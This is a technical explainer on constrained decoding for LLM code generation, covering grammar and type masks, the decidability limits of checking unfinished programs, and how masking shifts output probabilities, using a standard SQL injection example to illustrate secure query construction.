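# Why grammar and token-level constraints cannot guarantee correct or secure generated code, and what verification adds

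## How a model writes a program and where a constraint can act

Large language models write programs as text, a short piece at a time, from left to right. This process does not guarantee a valid program, let alone a correct or secure one. Constrained decoding techniques limit the choice of each next piece by a formal rule, most often the grammar of a programming language, so that the finished text obeys the rule. They guarantee only what the rule covers. A grammatical program can still compute the wrong result, and even one that computes the right result may let an unauthorized user delete a database. Compilers, tests, security scanners and mathematical proofs examine other aspects of a program, usually at other times. Comparing these methods requires knowing how a model generates text and where a constraint or check can intervene.

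### One token at a time

A model writes a program in pieces called tokens, which come from a fixed vocabulary. A token is often only part of a word or symbol. *SynCode* (Ugare, Suresh and colleagues, 2024) shows the Python keyword `def` as a single token and the rarer name `incr_list` as several.

At each step, the model takes the prompt and the prefix, which is the part of the program written so far, and computes a score for every token in the vocabulary. A standard formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities, and a decoding procedure uses them to pick a token. Greedy decoding picks the most likely token. Sampling picks one at random according to the probabilities, usually after discarding unlikely tokens. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most likely tokens, and top-p sampling keeps the smallest set whose combined probability reaches a threshold p. The chosen token is added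 to the prefix, and the process repeats until the procedure picks an end-of-sequence token or the text reaches a length limit.

The vocabulary contains all the common single characters, so a model can in principle write any string, including every correct program and every broken one. Training makes broken programs less likely but not impossible.

### The decoding loop

Constrained decoding inserts a question between picking a token and keeping it: can the program still turn out well? Nagy, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *ChopChop*, call a prefix completable if some further text can turn it into a string that meets the constraint. With $\omega$ for the prefix, $\omega'$ for the (possibly empty) further text and $\Phi$ for the constraint,

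$$\text{completable}(\omega, \Phi) \iff \exists \omega'.\ \Phi(\omega\omega').$$

The constraint can be anything one can state about a string, for instance that it parses, that it type-checks or that it contains a certain function name. Mündler, He and colleagues (2025), in *Type-Constrained Code Generation with Language Models*, lay out the loop roughly as follows:

1. Feed the prompt and the current prefix to the model and obtain a probability for every token.
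2. Sample a token.
3. If it is an ordinary token, ask whether the prefix plus this token is completable. If so, keep it and return to step 1.
4. If it is the end-of-sequence token, ask whether the prefix is already a complete, valid program. If so, stop and return the program.
5. If the answer was no, set that token's probability to zero, rescale the others so that they again add up to one, and return to step 2.

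The guarantee follows by induction. The empty prefix is completable, every token that survives step 3 leaves the prefix completable, and generation can end only with a valid program. The resampling must eventually stop because the vocabulary is finite and a completable prefix always has at least one acceptable next token. A retry takes little compute because it does not need another run of the model.

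Many systems check the whole vocabulary at once instead of one sampled token at a time. The result is a token mask, a yes-or-no list over the vocabulary, and every token marked "no" gets probability zero. (The rescaling also shifts the odds between whole programs, with side effects of its own.)

How much a mask rules out depends entirely on the constraint behind it. Mündler and colleagues give an example in TypeScript, a typed version of JavaScript. The variable `num` holds a number, and the program so far ends in the unfinished call `parseInt(num`. Consider five ways to go on:

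| Next piece of text | Problem | Grammar mask | Type mask |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| `;` | breaks the syntax | rejects | rejects |
| `ber` | makes `number`, a name nobody declared | accepts | rejects |
| `()` | calls a number as if it were a function | accepts | rejects |
| `, 10)` | passes a number where `parseInt` takes a string | accepts | rejects |
| `.toString()` | none | accepts | accepts |

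Without constraints, the model CodeLlama 34B wrote `, 10)`. Grammar-constrained decoding, which masks tokens using the grammar alone, allows this output. With type-constrained decoding, which also masks tokens using the type rules, the same model wrote `.toString()`.

A constraint can also apply to what a program computes, which is called semantic constrained decoding. Nagy and colleagues use the toy task of writing a sum of odd integers with an even total. After the prefix `1+2`, the decoder must reject the token `+`, because it would make the even number 2 a summand, but it can allow the token `2`, because the text can still become `1+221`.

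An ordinary compiler or parser cannot answer the question in step 3, because it judges finished programs. For example, `1 + myString` might be a type error on its own but can be continued as `1 + myString.length`, which is valid. Checking prefixes therefore requires a separate checker, which is a lot of work to write for a full language. *Generative Compilation* (Mündler-Sasahara, Venev and colleagues, 2026) notes that the compiler part of the Rust codebase alone has more than 600,000 lines. Even plain grammar masks are tricky to build, because a model's token can cover part of a language symbol or several symbols together. In *Flexible and Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding*, Park, Zhou and D'Antoni (2025) found existing tools that masked tokens they should have allowed. The loop also gives no guarantee about a program it doesn't finish. In Ugare and colleagues' Python and Go experiments,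 the remaining syntax errors came from programs that hit the length limit before they were complete.

The method was developed in semantic parsing, the task of translating a sentence into a formal expression such as a database query. According to *A Survey on Semantic Parsing* (2018), Yin and Neubig restricted a decoder to the syntax of its target language in 2017, and Krishnamurthy and colleagues enforced type constraints the same year. *Constrained Language Models Yield Few-Shot Semantic Parsers* (2021) applied grammar constraints to pretrained language models. The method later spread from semantic parsing and structured data formats to general-purpose languages such as Python and Go.

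### Sound and complete checks

A check is sound if it never accepts a program that violates the property, and complete if it never rejects a program that satisfies it. Applied to prefixes, a sound check accepts only those that can be extended to a program that satisfies the property, and a complete check accepts all of them. It is easy to achieve only one of these, because a check that rejects everything is sound and one that accepts everything is complete.

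An unsound prefix check lets the decoder reach prefixes that cannot be completed into a valid program. Nagy and colleagues point out that invalid programs are still rejected if a sound check of the finished text comes last. An incomplete prefix check rejects some valid programs, possibly including the one the model was most likely to write. Nagy and colleagues prove that if the prefix check is complete, constrained decoding with top-k or top-p sampling can still return every valid program that unconstrained sampling could, with at least the same probability. A prefix check can be both sound and complete for context-free grammars, the kind of rule system that describes the syntax of most programming languages, but for many richer properties no algorithm can be both.

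Ugare and colleagues use the two words the other way round, calling their system sound because it keeps every valid token.

### Five ways to intervene

A token mask forbids some tokens, while a token preference makes some likelier without forbidding any, through prompt instructions, further training or reweighting at decoding. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) give an example in *Constrained LLM Generation over a Refinement Order of Grammar Fragments*. TileLang, a small language for tensor computations, uses the name `T.Tensor` where a neighbouring language has `T.Buffer`, and one frontier model wrote `T.Buffer` in every sample. An instruction to use the right name can reduce the error rate, but the model can still produce the wrong one. A mask can rule out the wrong name however strongly the model prefers it. Zhang and colleagues also note that a mask controls what the decoder can emit, but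 does not guarantee that generation ends or that the program behaves correctly.

Masking also requires access to the token probabilities, which outside users of most closed frontier models do not have. The companies behind these models apply their own masks for data formats. Anthropic's *Structured outputs* documentation says that constrained decoding guarantees responses that match a given JSON schema (a description of which fields the data must have), and OpenAI's *Function calling* guide describes a strict mode for the arguments a model passes to a tool. Such a schema can require a text field named `code`, but it does not constrain the program inside that field.

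The remaining options give the model information instead of restricting it, or judge the program from outside. Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues compare several of them on a short Rust function. Its fault comes down to three lines, simplified here and with other names:

```rust
let header = &message[..8];
message.drain(..8);
let urgent = header.contains("!");
```

The first line makes `header` a reference to the first eight bytes of `message`, not a copy. The second line removes those bytes from `message`, and the third still uses `header`, which Rust forbids.

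With feedback after writing, the model finishes the whole function, and if the compiler rejects it, the error message goes back to the model for another attempt. This works with any model and any existing compiler. The same loop can also return the results of running the program, which is called execution feedback. OpenAI's guide describes the general form, in which an application executes code at the model's request and returns the output. But the errors arrive all at once, after the function is finished, so everything written after the first fatal mistake may build on it.

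A mask acts earlier but awkwardly. The prefix `let urgent = header` can still be completed, because `header` could be the start of a longer name. Adding a full stop would rule out any valid completion, so the mask forbids it, and the decoder has to continue with a name that the program has not yet defined. The sensible repair is to copy the text in the first line instead of referring to it, but the decoder cannot revise that line, and the model receives no explanation of why the full stop was forbidden.

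Feedback during writing aims to catch mistakes early while still letting the model revise earlier code. Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues' system completes the unfinished program with placeholders so that the normal Rust compiler can process it. It passes the error message to the model as soon as the mistake becomes unavoidable, and the model can then go back and fix the first line.

A proof needs a specification, which states precisely what the program must or must not do. *AGDecode* (Maghera, Arya and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual method as reducing the program to logical conditions and passing them to an automatic solver. If the solver succeeds, the specified property holds for every input the specification covers, whereas a test covers only the inputs somebody tried. Proof and masking can overlap, as in AGDecode, which runs solvers inside the decoding loop for C programs. One of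 its examples ends in `*x = 16 / num`, and nothing before it rules out `num` being zero. Later code cannot fix this, so the decoder has to reject the division before it is complete.

A verifier here means any tool that checks a program against a property. It can be a compiler, a test suite, a working attack (an exploit), a proof checker or a static analyser, which looks for faults in program text without running it.

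### Four things to want from a program

A programmer may want a program to parse, type-check, do its task and resist attack. Parsing depends only on the form of the text. Doing the task, or functional correctness, and resisting attack both depend on the program's semantics, which is what it does when it runs. Type-checking falls in between because it inspects the text to rule out some misbehaviour. In the TypeScript programs that Mündler and colleagues collected from open models of 2 to 34 billion parameters, syntax errors made up only 6% of compilation errors and 3.5% of functional errors. Type errors made up the other 94% of compilation errors.

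A running example helps to keep the four apart. It adapts a task from CodeGuard+, the benchmark that Fu, Baker and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Constrained Decoding for Secure Code Generation*. A website keeps its subscribers in a database table called `users`, and a Python function has to delete the email address that a visitor submits:

```python
@app.route('/unsubscribe')
def unsubscribe():
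    email = request.args.get('email')  # supplied by the visitor
    uid = session.get('user_id')       # set when the visitor signs in
    db = sqlite3.connect("users.db")
    cursor = db.cursor()
    # one of the lines A to E goes here
    db.commit()
    return "Done"
```

Five versions differ in a single line:

```python
# A
cursor.execute("DELETE FROM users WHERE id = ? AND email = '" + email + "'", (uid,))
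# B
cursor.execute("DELETE FROM users WHERE id = ? AND email = ?", (uid, email))
# C
cursor.execute("SELECT ?", (email,))
# D
cursor.execute("DELETE FROM users WHERE id = ? AND email = ?", (uid, email)
# E
cursor.execute("DELETE FROM users WHERE email = ?", (email,))
```

Version A works for ordinary addresses, but it builds the database query by joining strings, which allows SQL injection. A visitor who submits `' OR '1'='1` instead of an address changes the query's condition to one that is true for every row, so the query deletes them all.

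Version B does the same job and passes the address as a parameter. The question mark is a placeholder, and the database treats whatever fills it as data, never as part of the command. B is the version to aim for. (A strict reviewer would also object to a deletion that a plain web link can trigger; the example leaves that aside.)

Version C also passes the address as a parameter, but its query only returns the address and deletes nothing. Fu and colleagues found this line in the output of a model that other researchers had tuned to write secure code.

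Version D is B without its last closing parenthesis, and Python cannot parse it.

Version E has no injection flaw and deletes the address it receives, but it drops the condition on `id`, so anyone can delete anyone else's address. That condition is an addition to the original task. Version E satisfies the benchmark's prompt as literally written, because the prompt requires only that the submitted address be deleted.

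### Counting successes

Since sampling is random, studies generate many programs per task and report rates. The most common one is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k generated programs passes the task's functional tests. For n programs of which c pass, the estimate for one task is

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k},$$

and the study averages it over all tasks. For k = 1 the formula shrinks to c/n, so pass@1 is simply the share of single attempts that pass.

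Security must be measured separately, because Fu and colleagues wrote their unit tests to check only function, and an unsafe program that works will pass them. The rate of secure programs is also misleading on its own, because it can count programs that do nothing. When asked for a function that pings a web address, the security-tuned model once returned only comments, which contain no vulnerability. The joint rate, which Fu and colleagues call secure-pass@1, counts only programs that are both functional and secure. If 7 of 10 programs pass the tests and 4 of those 7 also pass the security check, pass@1 is 70% and secure-pass@1 is 40%.

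Each study that reports a joint rate defines "secure" by its own test. Fu and colleagues ran two static analysers, CodeQL and Sonar, and counted a program as secure only if neither reported a vulnerability. Other studies test programs by attacking them, and the same programs can score quite differently under the two methods.

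## What a check on an unfinished program can decide

The decoding loop depends on testing whether a prefix is completable, and how well an algorithm can do this varies widely with the constraint. An algorithm can check for matching brackets exactly with very little computation. Checking names and types takes a more complex algorithm, and for most questions about what a program does, no algorithm gives the right answer every time.

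### Names and the limits of grammars

A context-free grammar consists of rules such as `call ::= name "(" arguments ")"`. Each rule lets a category (here `call`) expand into a pattern, regardless of the surrounding text. Arguments can contain further calls, so the rules allow nesting to any depth. A parser keeps the open brackets on a stack, so after any prefix the stack holds exactly the brackets that still have to be closed.

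Version D of the unsubscribe function lacks its last closing parenthesis. A grammar mask accepts the faulty line because Python allows a call to run over several lines. It rejects `db` at the start of the next line because, once `db` is added, no continuation can make the program valid Python.

Such rules cannot require a program to declare each name before using it. Zhang and colleagues give the proof, which runs by contradiction. Suppose some context-free grammar described exactly the programs that declare every name they use. Keep only the programs of the form `decl w; use v`, where `w` and `v` are strings of the letters a and b. That form is a regular pattern, the simple kind that a text search can match, and filtering a context-free language by a regular pattern always leaves a context-free language. In the programs that remain, `v` must equal `w`. Deleting the fixed words, which also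 preserves context-freeness, leaves the set

$$\{\, w\#w : w \in \{a,b\}^+ \,\}.$$

A textbook result shows that no context-free grammar describes this set. Roughly, a stack returns letters in reverse order, so it can compare a word with its mirror image but not with a copy. Robert Floyd published a similar result in 1962, showing that ALGOL 60, one of the first languages with a formal grammar, was not context-free.

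Compilers therefore parse with a grammar and look names up separately in a table. Zhang and colleagues move the lookup into the decoding loop. With an ordinary grammar mask, a small model writing TileLang produced `T.gemm(ictensor_q_newQ, B_shared, C_local)`, although the program had never declared `ictensor_q_newQ`. Their system records each declaration as the model writes it. When the model reaches a position that requires a declared name, the system inserts the current list into a small grammar, such as `"A_shared" | "B_shared" | "C_local"`, and builds the mask from that. Each of these grammars is context-free, but it applies to only one position in one program.

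Nobody can prepare all such lists in advance, because programs can declare infinitely many different sets of names. A finite collection would have to use the same list for two different sets, and for at least one of them, the list would admit an undeclared name or exclude a declared one. If only $n$ names existed, $2^n$ grammars would be enough, one for each possible set of declared names.

The method eliminated undeclared names in all of Zhang and colleagues' tests, and its throughput was 10.6 to 17.8% lower than that of an existing grammar-masking engine. But the model can still pick the wrong declared name, or use the right one in a wrong calculation. In a test with eight samples on a production kernel, only 62% of the programs computed the right numbers.

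### Types need a search

Checking typing rules uses the same table of names and adds a harder test. The prefix `parseInt(num` from Mündler and colleagues' example can be completed only if some chain of operations leads from a number to a string. Their system searches for such a chain in a graph whose nodes are types and whose edges are operations. From `number`, the member `.toString` leads to a function that takes no arguments and returns a string, and calling that function leads to `string`. The problem of deciding whether any expression of a required type exists is called type inhabitation.

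Mündler and colleagues' search is sound. Nagy and colleagues note that no check for their own type-safety problem can be both sound and complete, and they chose completeness. Their check, which covers a small part of TypeScript, therefore sometimes accepts a prefix that has no well-typed completion.

Function calls cause most of the difficulty. While the function and its argument are both undetermined, infinitely many pairs of types would fit together. Nagy and colleagues' check restricts the argument only once the function is fixed. This loses little precision in practice, because code is generated from left to right and the function is complete before its argument begins.

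### Rice's theorem and the end of the program

Checking a program's behaviour faces a more basic obstacle. In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice proved that no algorithm can decide, for every program in a Turing-complete language, whether the program has a given behavioural property. The result covers any property that depends only on what a program computes, not on its text, and that some programs have and others lack. Turing-complete languages can express any computation and include nearly all general-purpose programming languages.

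One example is the property "returns 0 on every input". For any program M, a second program that runs M and then returns 0 has this property exactly when M halts. A test for the property would therefore solve the halting problem, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can. The same argument applies to effects, since a program that runs M and then deletes every subscriber is harmless exactly when M never halts.

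A mask that enforced such a property exactly would be an algorithm of this impossible kind. Mündler and colleagues' loop admits the end-of-sequence token only if the text so far is a valid program. Suppose "valid" meant "has the property" and the mask never wrongly accepted or rejected a token. We could then test any finished program by giving the mask the program's own tokens one by one, instead of the model's, followed by the end-of-sequence token. If the program has the property, the mask accepts every token, because the rest of the program completes each prefix, and then accepts the end-of-sequence token. If the program lacks the property, the mask rejects the end-of-sequence token or an earlier one. The mask therefore decides whether any given program has the property.

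Rice's theorem rules out only a test that always answers and is right about every program. A test may still decide many programs correctly and reject the rest without deciding them. The theorem also doesn't apply to properties of the program's text, such as its length or whether a certain function name is absent.

### A prefix is harder to judge than a program

Completability can be undecidable even when every finished program is easy to check. For example, suppose every program in a language has the form `halts_within(M, n)`, where M is the code of some other program and n is a number. The program runs M for n steps and returns true if M has stopped by then. If the constraint is that the program returns true, running a finished program always shows whether it meets the constraint, because the run takes a limited number of steps. But some number successfully completes the prefix `halts_within(M,`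 exactly when M halts, so a completability test for this language would solve the halting problem.

Nagy and colleagues treat a prefix as the set of all programs that begin with it, and ask whether this set contains a program that satisfies the constraint. Researchers in program synthesis, the automatic construction of programs from specifications, have long studied this question under the name realizability. Hu, D'Antoni and colleagues (2020) point out in *Exact and Approximate Methods for Proving Unrealizability of Syntax-Guided Synthesis Problems* that a systematic search will eventually find a working program if the set contains one, but may never end if it contains none. Proving that there is none requires ruling out infinitely many programs at once. A mask should reject a token only if no continuation could work, so each rejection requires such a proof.

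A short argument can sometimes show that no program in the set is correct. In one of Hu and colleagues' examples, the grammar generates only 0 and sums of the form x+x+x+...+0 in which the number of x's is a multiple of three. The task is to compute 2x+2. When x = 1, the programs can return only 0, 3, 6 and so on, but the correct output is 4. For linear arithmetic on whole numbers and finitely many test inputs, their algorithm can always decide whether any program in the set gives the correct outputs. Their tool proved that 70 of 132 benchmark problems had no solution.

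No such algorithm exists for many other sets of programs. *What's Decidable about Syntax-Guided Synthesis?* (Caulfield, Rabe and colleagues, 2015) shows this for expressions built only from bit strings, concatenation and a test for equality. The proof starts from two arbitrary context-free grammars and encodes each letter as a fixed-length block of bits. A combined grammar then generates expressions of the form `s1 = s2`, with one side from each original grammar. Any single expression is trivial to evaluate. But the combined grammar generates a true expression exactly when the two original grammars have a string in common, and no algorithm can decide that in general.

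Restricting the grammar can therefore make the problem harder. Caulfield and colleagues also show that the problem is decidable for bit strings of fixed length if the grammar allows every available operation, because only finitely many functions exist and an algorithm can try them all. This is little help in practice, since there are $2^{2048}$ functions from one byte to one byte.

*Unrealizability Logic* (Kim, D'Antoni and Reps, 2022) proves that the question is undecidable even for programs without loops. The proof uses a two-counter machine, a minimal computer whose halting problem is undecidable. It turns each of the machine's instructions into a grammar rule that produces code with the same effect, and only the rule for the halt instruction produces code that sets a variable `h` to 1. Repeated use of these rules replaces loops, and the resulting set contains a program that sets `h` to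 1 if and only if the machine halts. The paper also shows that the question is decidable, even for programs with loops, if the variables have finitely many possible values.

Loops cause a further problem for tools that reason about a whole set of programs at once. *Semantics of Sets of Programs* (Kim, Nagy and colleagues, 2024) analyses this problem. Suppose a set contains two possible loop bodies, one that always sets a variable to 0 and one that always sets it to 1. A tool that records only which outputs the set can produce for each input will record "0 or 1" every time. It then cannot exclude a loop that produces 0 in one round and 1 in the next, although no program in the set does this. The remedy is to track each program on several inputs together, and the paper proves that no simpler record is exact if the tool builds its results from those for smaller pieces of code. In one simple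 example, a loop starts at 0 and adds 1 until it reaches some even number, so it must end on an even number. Kim, Nagy and colleagues knew of no earlier technique that could prove this for all such loops at once.

### Sums of odd integers

Nagy and colleagues' toy task, a sum of odd integers with an even total, is decidable. After the prefix `1+2`, their system tracks two possibilities. The 2 may be a complete number, followed by a plus sign or the end, or it may be the first digit of a longer number such as 21 or 221. Each possibility covers infinitely many programs, but the system can store them in finite form because a sum is defined recursively, as either a number or a sum plus a number.

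Two filters then remove unsuitable programs. The first keeps only programs whose numbers all end in 1, 3, 5, 7 or 9. It removes every program in which 2 is a complete number and keeps those in which the 2 begins a longer number such as 21 or 221. The second filter tracks whether a total is odd or even, since two odd parts or two even parts add up to an even total. `1+21` passes both filters, so the prefix `1+2` is completable. After `1+2+`, the number 2 is complete, so the first filter removes every remaining program. When a filter reaches a part of the set that it has already processed, it reuses the earlier result, so the calculation ends.

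The two requirements affect decoding differently. An even number becomes a permanent mistake once a plus sign follows it, but the model can always correct an odd total by appending `+1`. The requirement of an even total therefore never blocks a digit or a plus sign, and only prevents the model from stopping while the total is odd.

### Later code can rescue most prefixes

Most requirements on the behaviour of ordinary code resemble the even total. Suppose the task is to sort a list, and the model has written ten lines that store irrelevant results in local variables. A completion can ignore those variables, sort the list and return it, so an exact mask for "sorts the list" would accept all ten lines. Nagy and colleagues apply the same reasoning to a small functional language. Their check rejects nothing for its meaning while the model is still writing a definition such as `let dx = ...`,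 because the final expression need not use `dx`.

A mask for behaviour can therefore act only where the program does something that later code cannot undo, such as returning a value, sending output, crashing or entering an endless loop. Even a wrong `return` is not always final, because in Python a second definition of the same function replaces the first.

Some faults do commit the program at once. Consider this line of C:

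```c
int n = p->length;
```

This line reads the value that the pointer `p` points to. If `p` can be null when the program reaches this line, the program is already faulty, and the decoder cannot go back to insert a check above it. The unguarded division in Maghera and colleagues' C example has the same structure. By contrast, the unsubscribe function begins with `email = request.args.get('email')`, which stores whatever the visitor sent. The value may be malicious, but storing it is harmless, since later code may validate it or pass it to the database as a parameter. A mask that rejected unsafe input here would reject version B along with version A.

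Even the vulnerable query in version A is a final fault only under some specifications. Python's SQLite library does not make a deletion permanent until the program calls `db.commit()`. If the requirement is that no visitor can permanently delete other people's rows, later code could still count the deleted rows and undo the deletion if there are too many, so an exact mask would have to allow the vulnerable line and act only at the commit. If the requirement is instead that visitors can never change the structure of a query, the fault is final as soon as the call is complete, and the mask can act there.

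A type check can catch a conflict too late for the model to recover. In an example from Nagy and colleagues, a model declared a TypeScript variable as constant and, several lines later, wrote a loop that had to change it. The type check would forbid the assignment, but it had to accept the earlier declaration, which was legal on its own. Nagy and colleagues report that models typically cannot recover from such conflicts and at best continue with legal but useless text, such as blank space or comments.

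### Security across one run and several

Computer scientists distinguish security requirements by how many runs it takes to show a violation. A safety property requires that some bad event never happens. If a run violates it, the event occurs at a definite moment, and nothing the program does afterwards can undo the violation. "Never follow a null pointer" is a safety property, but "eventually answer every request" is not, because an answer may still come after any finite wait.

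In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Fred Schneider showed that a monitor that works by stopping a running program before a violation can enforce only safety properties. A token mask is similar in that it checks a growing sequence and blocks the next step, but it checks the program's text instead of a run. Because the program has no input yet, the mask has to account for every run of every possible completion, while a runtime monitor checks only the current run on its actual input. This makes the same safety property much harder to enforce while the model is still writing the program.

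Checking confidentiality often requires comparing several runs of a program. Suppose version E of the unsubscribe function returned the number of deleted rows instead of "Done". A visitor could submit somebody else's address and learn from the answer whether that person subscribes. Because "1" and "0" are both reasonable answers, the leak appears only when one compares two runs that receive the same request but differ in one private entry of the table. In *Hyperproperties* (2010), Michael Clarkson and Schneider gave the name "hyperproperties" to requirements on a program's whole set of runs. The standard example is noninterference, which requires that secret inputs make no difference to what an outsider can observe.

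A prefix check for noninterference would have to compare pairs of runs for each possible completion. Here too, later code can often make the finished program satisfy the property. As long as the function has not returned, it can discard the count and return "Done".

### Making a fault impossible to write

Guarantees about behaviour are still possible, because the impossibility results apply only to exact checks for broad classes of programs. A designer can accept a check that also rejects some good programs, or can narrow the class of programs. Proofs of finished programs rely on the first option.

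Nagy and colleagues use it during decoding, in a task where the model must rewrite an expression without changing its result. No algorithm can decide in general whether two programs are equivalent, so their system starts from the original expression and a list of rewrite rules, such as replacing x + y by y + x. It builds a compact record of the expressions that the rules reach within a fixed budget, and the mask admits only programs that match this record. If the rules are correct, every finished program computes the same result as the original. However, the mask also rejects equivalent programs that the rules do not reach, and the method works only if there is already a correct program to start from.

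Narrower languages can allow exact checks. *Decidable Synthesis of Programs with Uninterpreted Functions* (2019) studies a class of programs whose functions are symbols with no built-in meaning, unlike addition or comparison. If a grammar meets certain conditions, an algorithm can decide whether it contains a program whose assertions all hold. In principle, this would permit an exact mask for such programs. The algorithm's running time grows linearly with the size of the grammar but doubly exponentially with the number of variables.

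For security, the most practical option may be a grammar in which the fault has no spelling. The following rules describe the only database call that a model may write, with one or two parameters:

```
db_call ::= "cursor.execute(" string ", (" name "," more "))"
string  ::= '"' character* '"'
more    ::= "" | " " name
```

Here `character` stands for any character except a quotation mark or a backslash. Version A does not fit these rules, because a plus sign follows its first string. Under the rules, the text of every query is fixed before the program runs, and a visitor's input can reach the database only as data. Rules about the program's text therefore guarantee that no input can change the structure of a query in any run. This does not contradict Rice's theorem, because the rules also reject some harmless programs, such as one that converts the input to a whole number before joining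 it to the query.

The guarantee holds only if the rest of the grammar allows no other way to access the database. The grammar must exclude Python's `eval`, which runs a string as code, other database libraries, and any way to call `cursor.execute` under another name. Preventing a fault in one line therefore requires restricting the whole language.

Stricter rules exclude more faults. The last column below adds the rule that every query on the `users` table must contain `id = ?`, with `uid` as its value:

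| Version | Python grammar | Only parameterized queries | Also `id = ?` for `users` |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A: joins strings | accepts | rejects | rejects |
| B: correct | accepts | accepts | accepts |
| C: deletes nothing | accepts | accepts | accepts |
| D: missing parenthesis | rejects | rejects | rejects |
| E: deletes anyone's address | accepts | accepts | rejects |

Version C passes in every column because it is safe, though useless. To exclude it, the grammar would have to require the deletion itself, which means that the person writing the rule would already have written the important line of the program. The check in the last column also relies on `uid` coming from the visitor's session. If an earlier line read it from the web address instead, the query would have the required form and still let anyone delete anyone's entry.

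Restrictions also remove useful programs. SQL parameters can stand for values but not for column names, so a page that lets visitors choose how to sort a table would need a separate fixed query for each column. *Proving Unrealizability for Syntax-Guided Synthesis* (2019) gives a more basic example. A grammar for simple arithmetic without if-then-else can express only linear functions, none of which returns the larger of two numbers.

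Someone also has to write a correct grammar. According to Zhang and colleagues, its pieces can come from experts or from existing descriptions, such as a database schema or a tool's list of options. Where neither exists, a strong model can propose them from a few example programs. An automatic test then checks that each piece accepts the examples and rejects deliberately faulty variants. Passing this test does not show that the grammar covers every dangerous position. If its author forgets to mark a place where a name can occur, the mask will not protect that place.

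A small mistake in the grammar can also let invalid code through. When Zhang and colleagues' system inserts a list of names into a rule, it has to put parentheses around the list. Without them, `"T.gemm(" "A" | "B" ")"` means a choice between the fragments `T.gemm(A` and `B)`, and neither is a valid call. They tested their insertion code with 90 strings that the grammar should accept and 772 that it should reject, and found no errors. When the list of names is empty, the system falls back to a looser grammar and loses the guarantee at that position.

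## What filtering tokens does to the model's probabilities

Even an error-free mask changes how often the model writes each valid program, because it shifts the probability of the forbidden tokens to the allowed ones.

### Masking and conditioning

Write $p(v \mid \omega)$ for the probability that the model gives token $v$ after the prefix $\omega$, and $A(\omega)$ for the set of tokens that the mask allows there. Masked decoding draws the next token from

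$$q(v \mid \omega) = \frac{p(v \mid \omega)}{\sum_{u \in A(\omega)} p(u \mid \omega)} \quad \text{for } v \in A(\omega)$$

and gives every other token probability zero. The distribution one would usually want is the model's own distribution over whole programs, conditioned on the finished program being valid:

$$p(y \mid \text{valid}) = \frac{p(y)}{P(\text{valid})} \quad \text{for valid } y.$$

Here $P(\text{valid})$ is the chance that the model writes a valid program without any mask.

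Suppose every program has two tokens, and the first is `a` with probability 0.6 or `b` with probability 0.4. After `a`, only a tenth of the probability for the second token falls on valid choices, while after `b` all of it does. Both `a` and `b` can begin a valid program, so the mask removes neither, and constrained decoding picks `a` 60% of the time. Sampling from the model's distribution conditioned on the whole program being valid would pick `a` with probability 0.06/0.46, or about 13%.

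| | Valid, starts with a | Valid, starts with b | Invalid |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model alone | 6% | 40% | 54% |
| Masking | 60% | 40% | 0% |
| Exact conditioning | 13% | 87% | 0% |

Masking moves the entire 54% probability of invalid programs to the few valid programs that start with `a`, because the invalid programs also start with `a`. Conditioning on validity instead divides that 54% between the valid programs that start with `a` and the other valid programs, in the ratio of their original probabilities, 6 to 40.

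Exact conditioning picks the next token $v$ with probability $p(v \mid \omega)\,h(\omega v)/h(\omega)$, where $h(\omega)$ is the probability that the model would produce a valid program if it continued freely from $\omega$. A mask only distinguishes prefixes that can be completed from those that cannot, without accounting for how likely the model is to complete them. Alpay and Senturk (2026), in *Attention Meets Reachability*, prove that the two methods give the same next-token probabilities at a given step exactly when $h$ is the same after every allowed token. In the example, $h$ is 0.1 after a and 1 after b, so the probabilities differ.

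Masking can produce a very different distribution from exact conditioning. In *Future Validity is the Missing Statistic*, Nie, Meng and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3-8B write short strings of balanced brackets and found a total variation distance of 0.996 between the two distributions, out of a possible 1. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same set of outputs. With a toy model, the distance was 0.418, and masked strings averaged 5.85 symbols, compared with 2.77 under exact conditioning. A longer string has more chances to go wrong, which lowers its probability under exact conditioning but not under masking.

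However, Qwen3-8B without a mask would have produced a valid bracket string only about once in ten million attempts, and the gap depends heavily on this rate. Neither method ever lowers the probability of a valid program, because both divide it by a number no greater than 1. The two resulting distributions therefore share at least $P(\text{valid})$, the model's original probability of writing a valid program, and the distance between them is at most $1 - P(\text{valid})$. In the two-token example the distance is 0.47 and the limit is 0.54. For a model that already writes valid programs 99% of the time, the distance is at most 0.01.

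### Repairs and their costs

No efficient method is known for computing $h$ exactly for grammars in general. Nie and colleagues show why with a model that picks every letter with equal probability, whatever came before. Under this model, the chance that a random string of length $n$ is valid is the number of valid strings of that length divided by the number of all strings of that length. An algorithm for $h$ could therefore also count a grammar's valid strings. This counting problem is #P-complete, so nobody knows an efficient way to solve it, and most computer scientists expect that there is none. The repairs avoid this calculation by drawing samples.

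Rejection sampling generates programs without constraints and discards the invalid ones. It samples exactly from the model's distribution over valid programs, but takes $1/P(\text{valid})$ attempts per valid program on average, or about two in the two-token example. The number can be much higher. In *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy*, Anaya Gonzalez, Vaidya and colleagues (2025) asked Llama-3.1-8B for test scripts for the SQLite database that fit a special grammar, and only 2 of 500 were valid.

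Sequential Monte Carlo develops many copies of the program side by side. *TreeCoder* (Princis, Sharma and David, 2026) describes a version in which each copy grows by one sampled token at a time, and copies that violate the constraint get a score of zero. When too few useful copies remain, the algorithm refills the population by duplicating survivors. With 100 copies of the two-token program, about 60 start with a and 40 with b. About 6 of the a copies and 40 of the b copies survive the second token. After refilling, about 13 of the 100 start with a, which is the correct share. The method has to generate 100 programs at once, and a small population can lose a good branch by chance.

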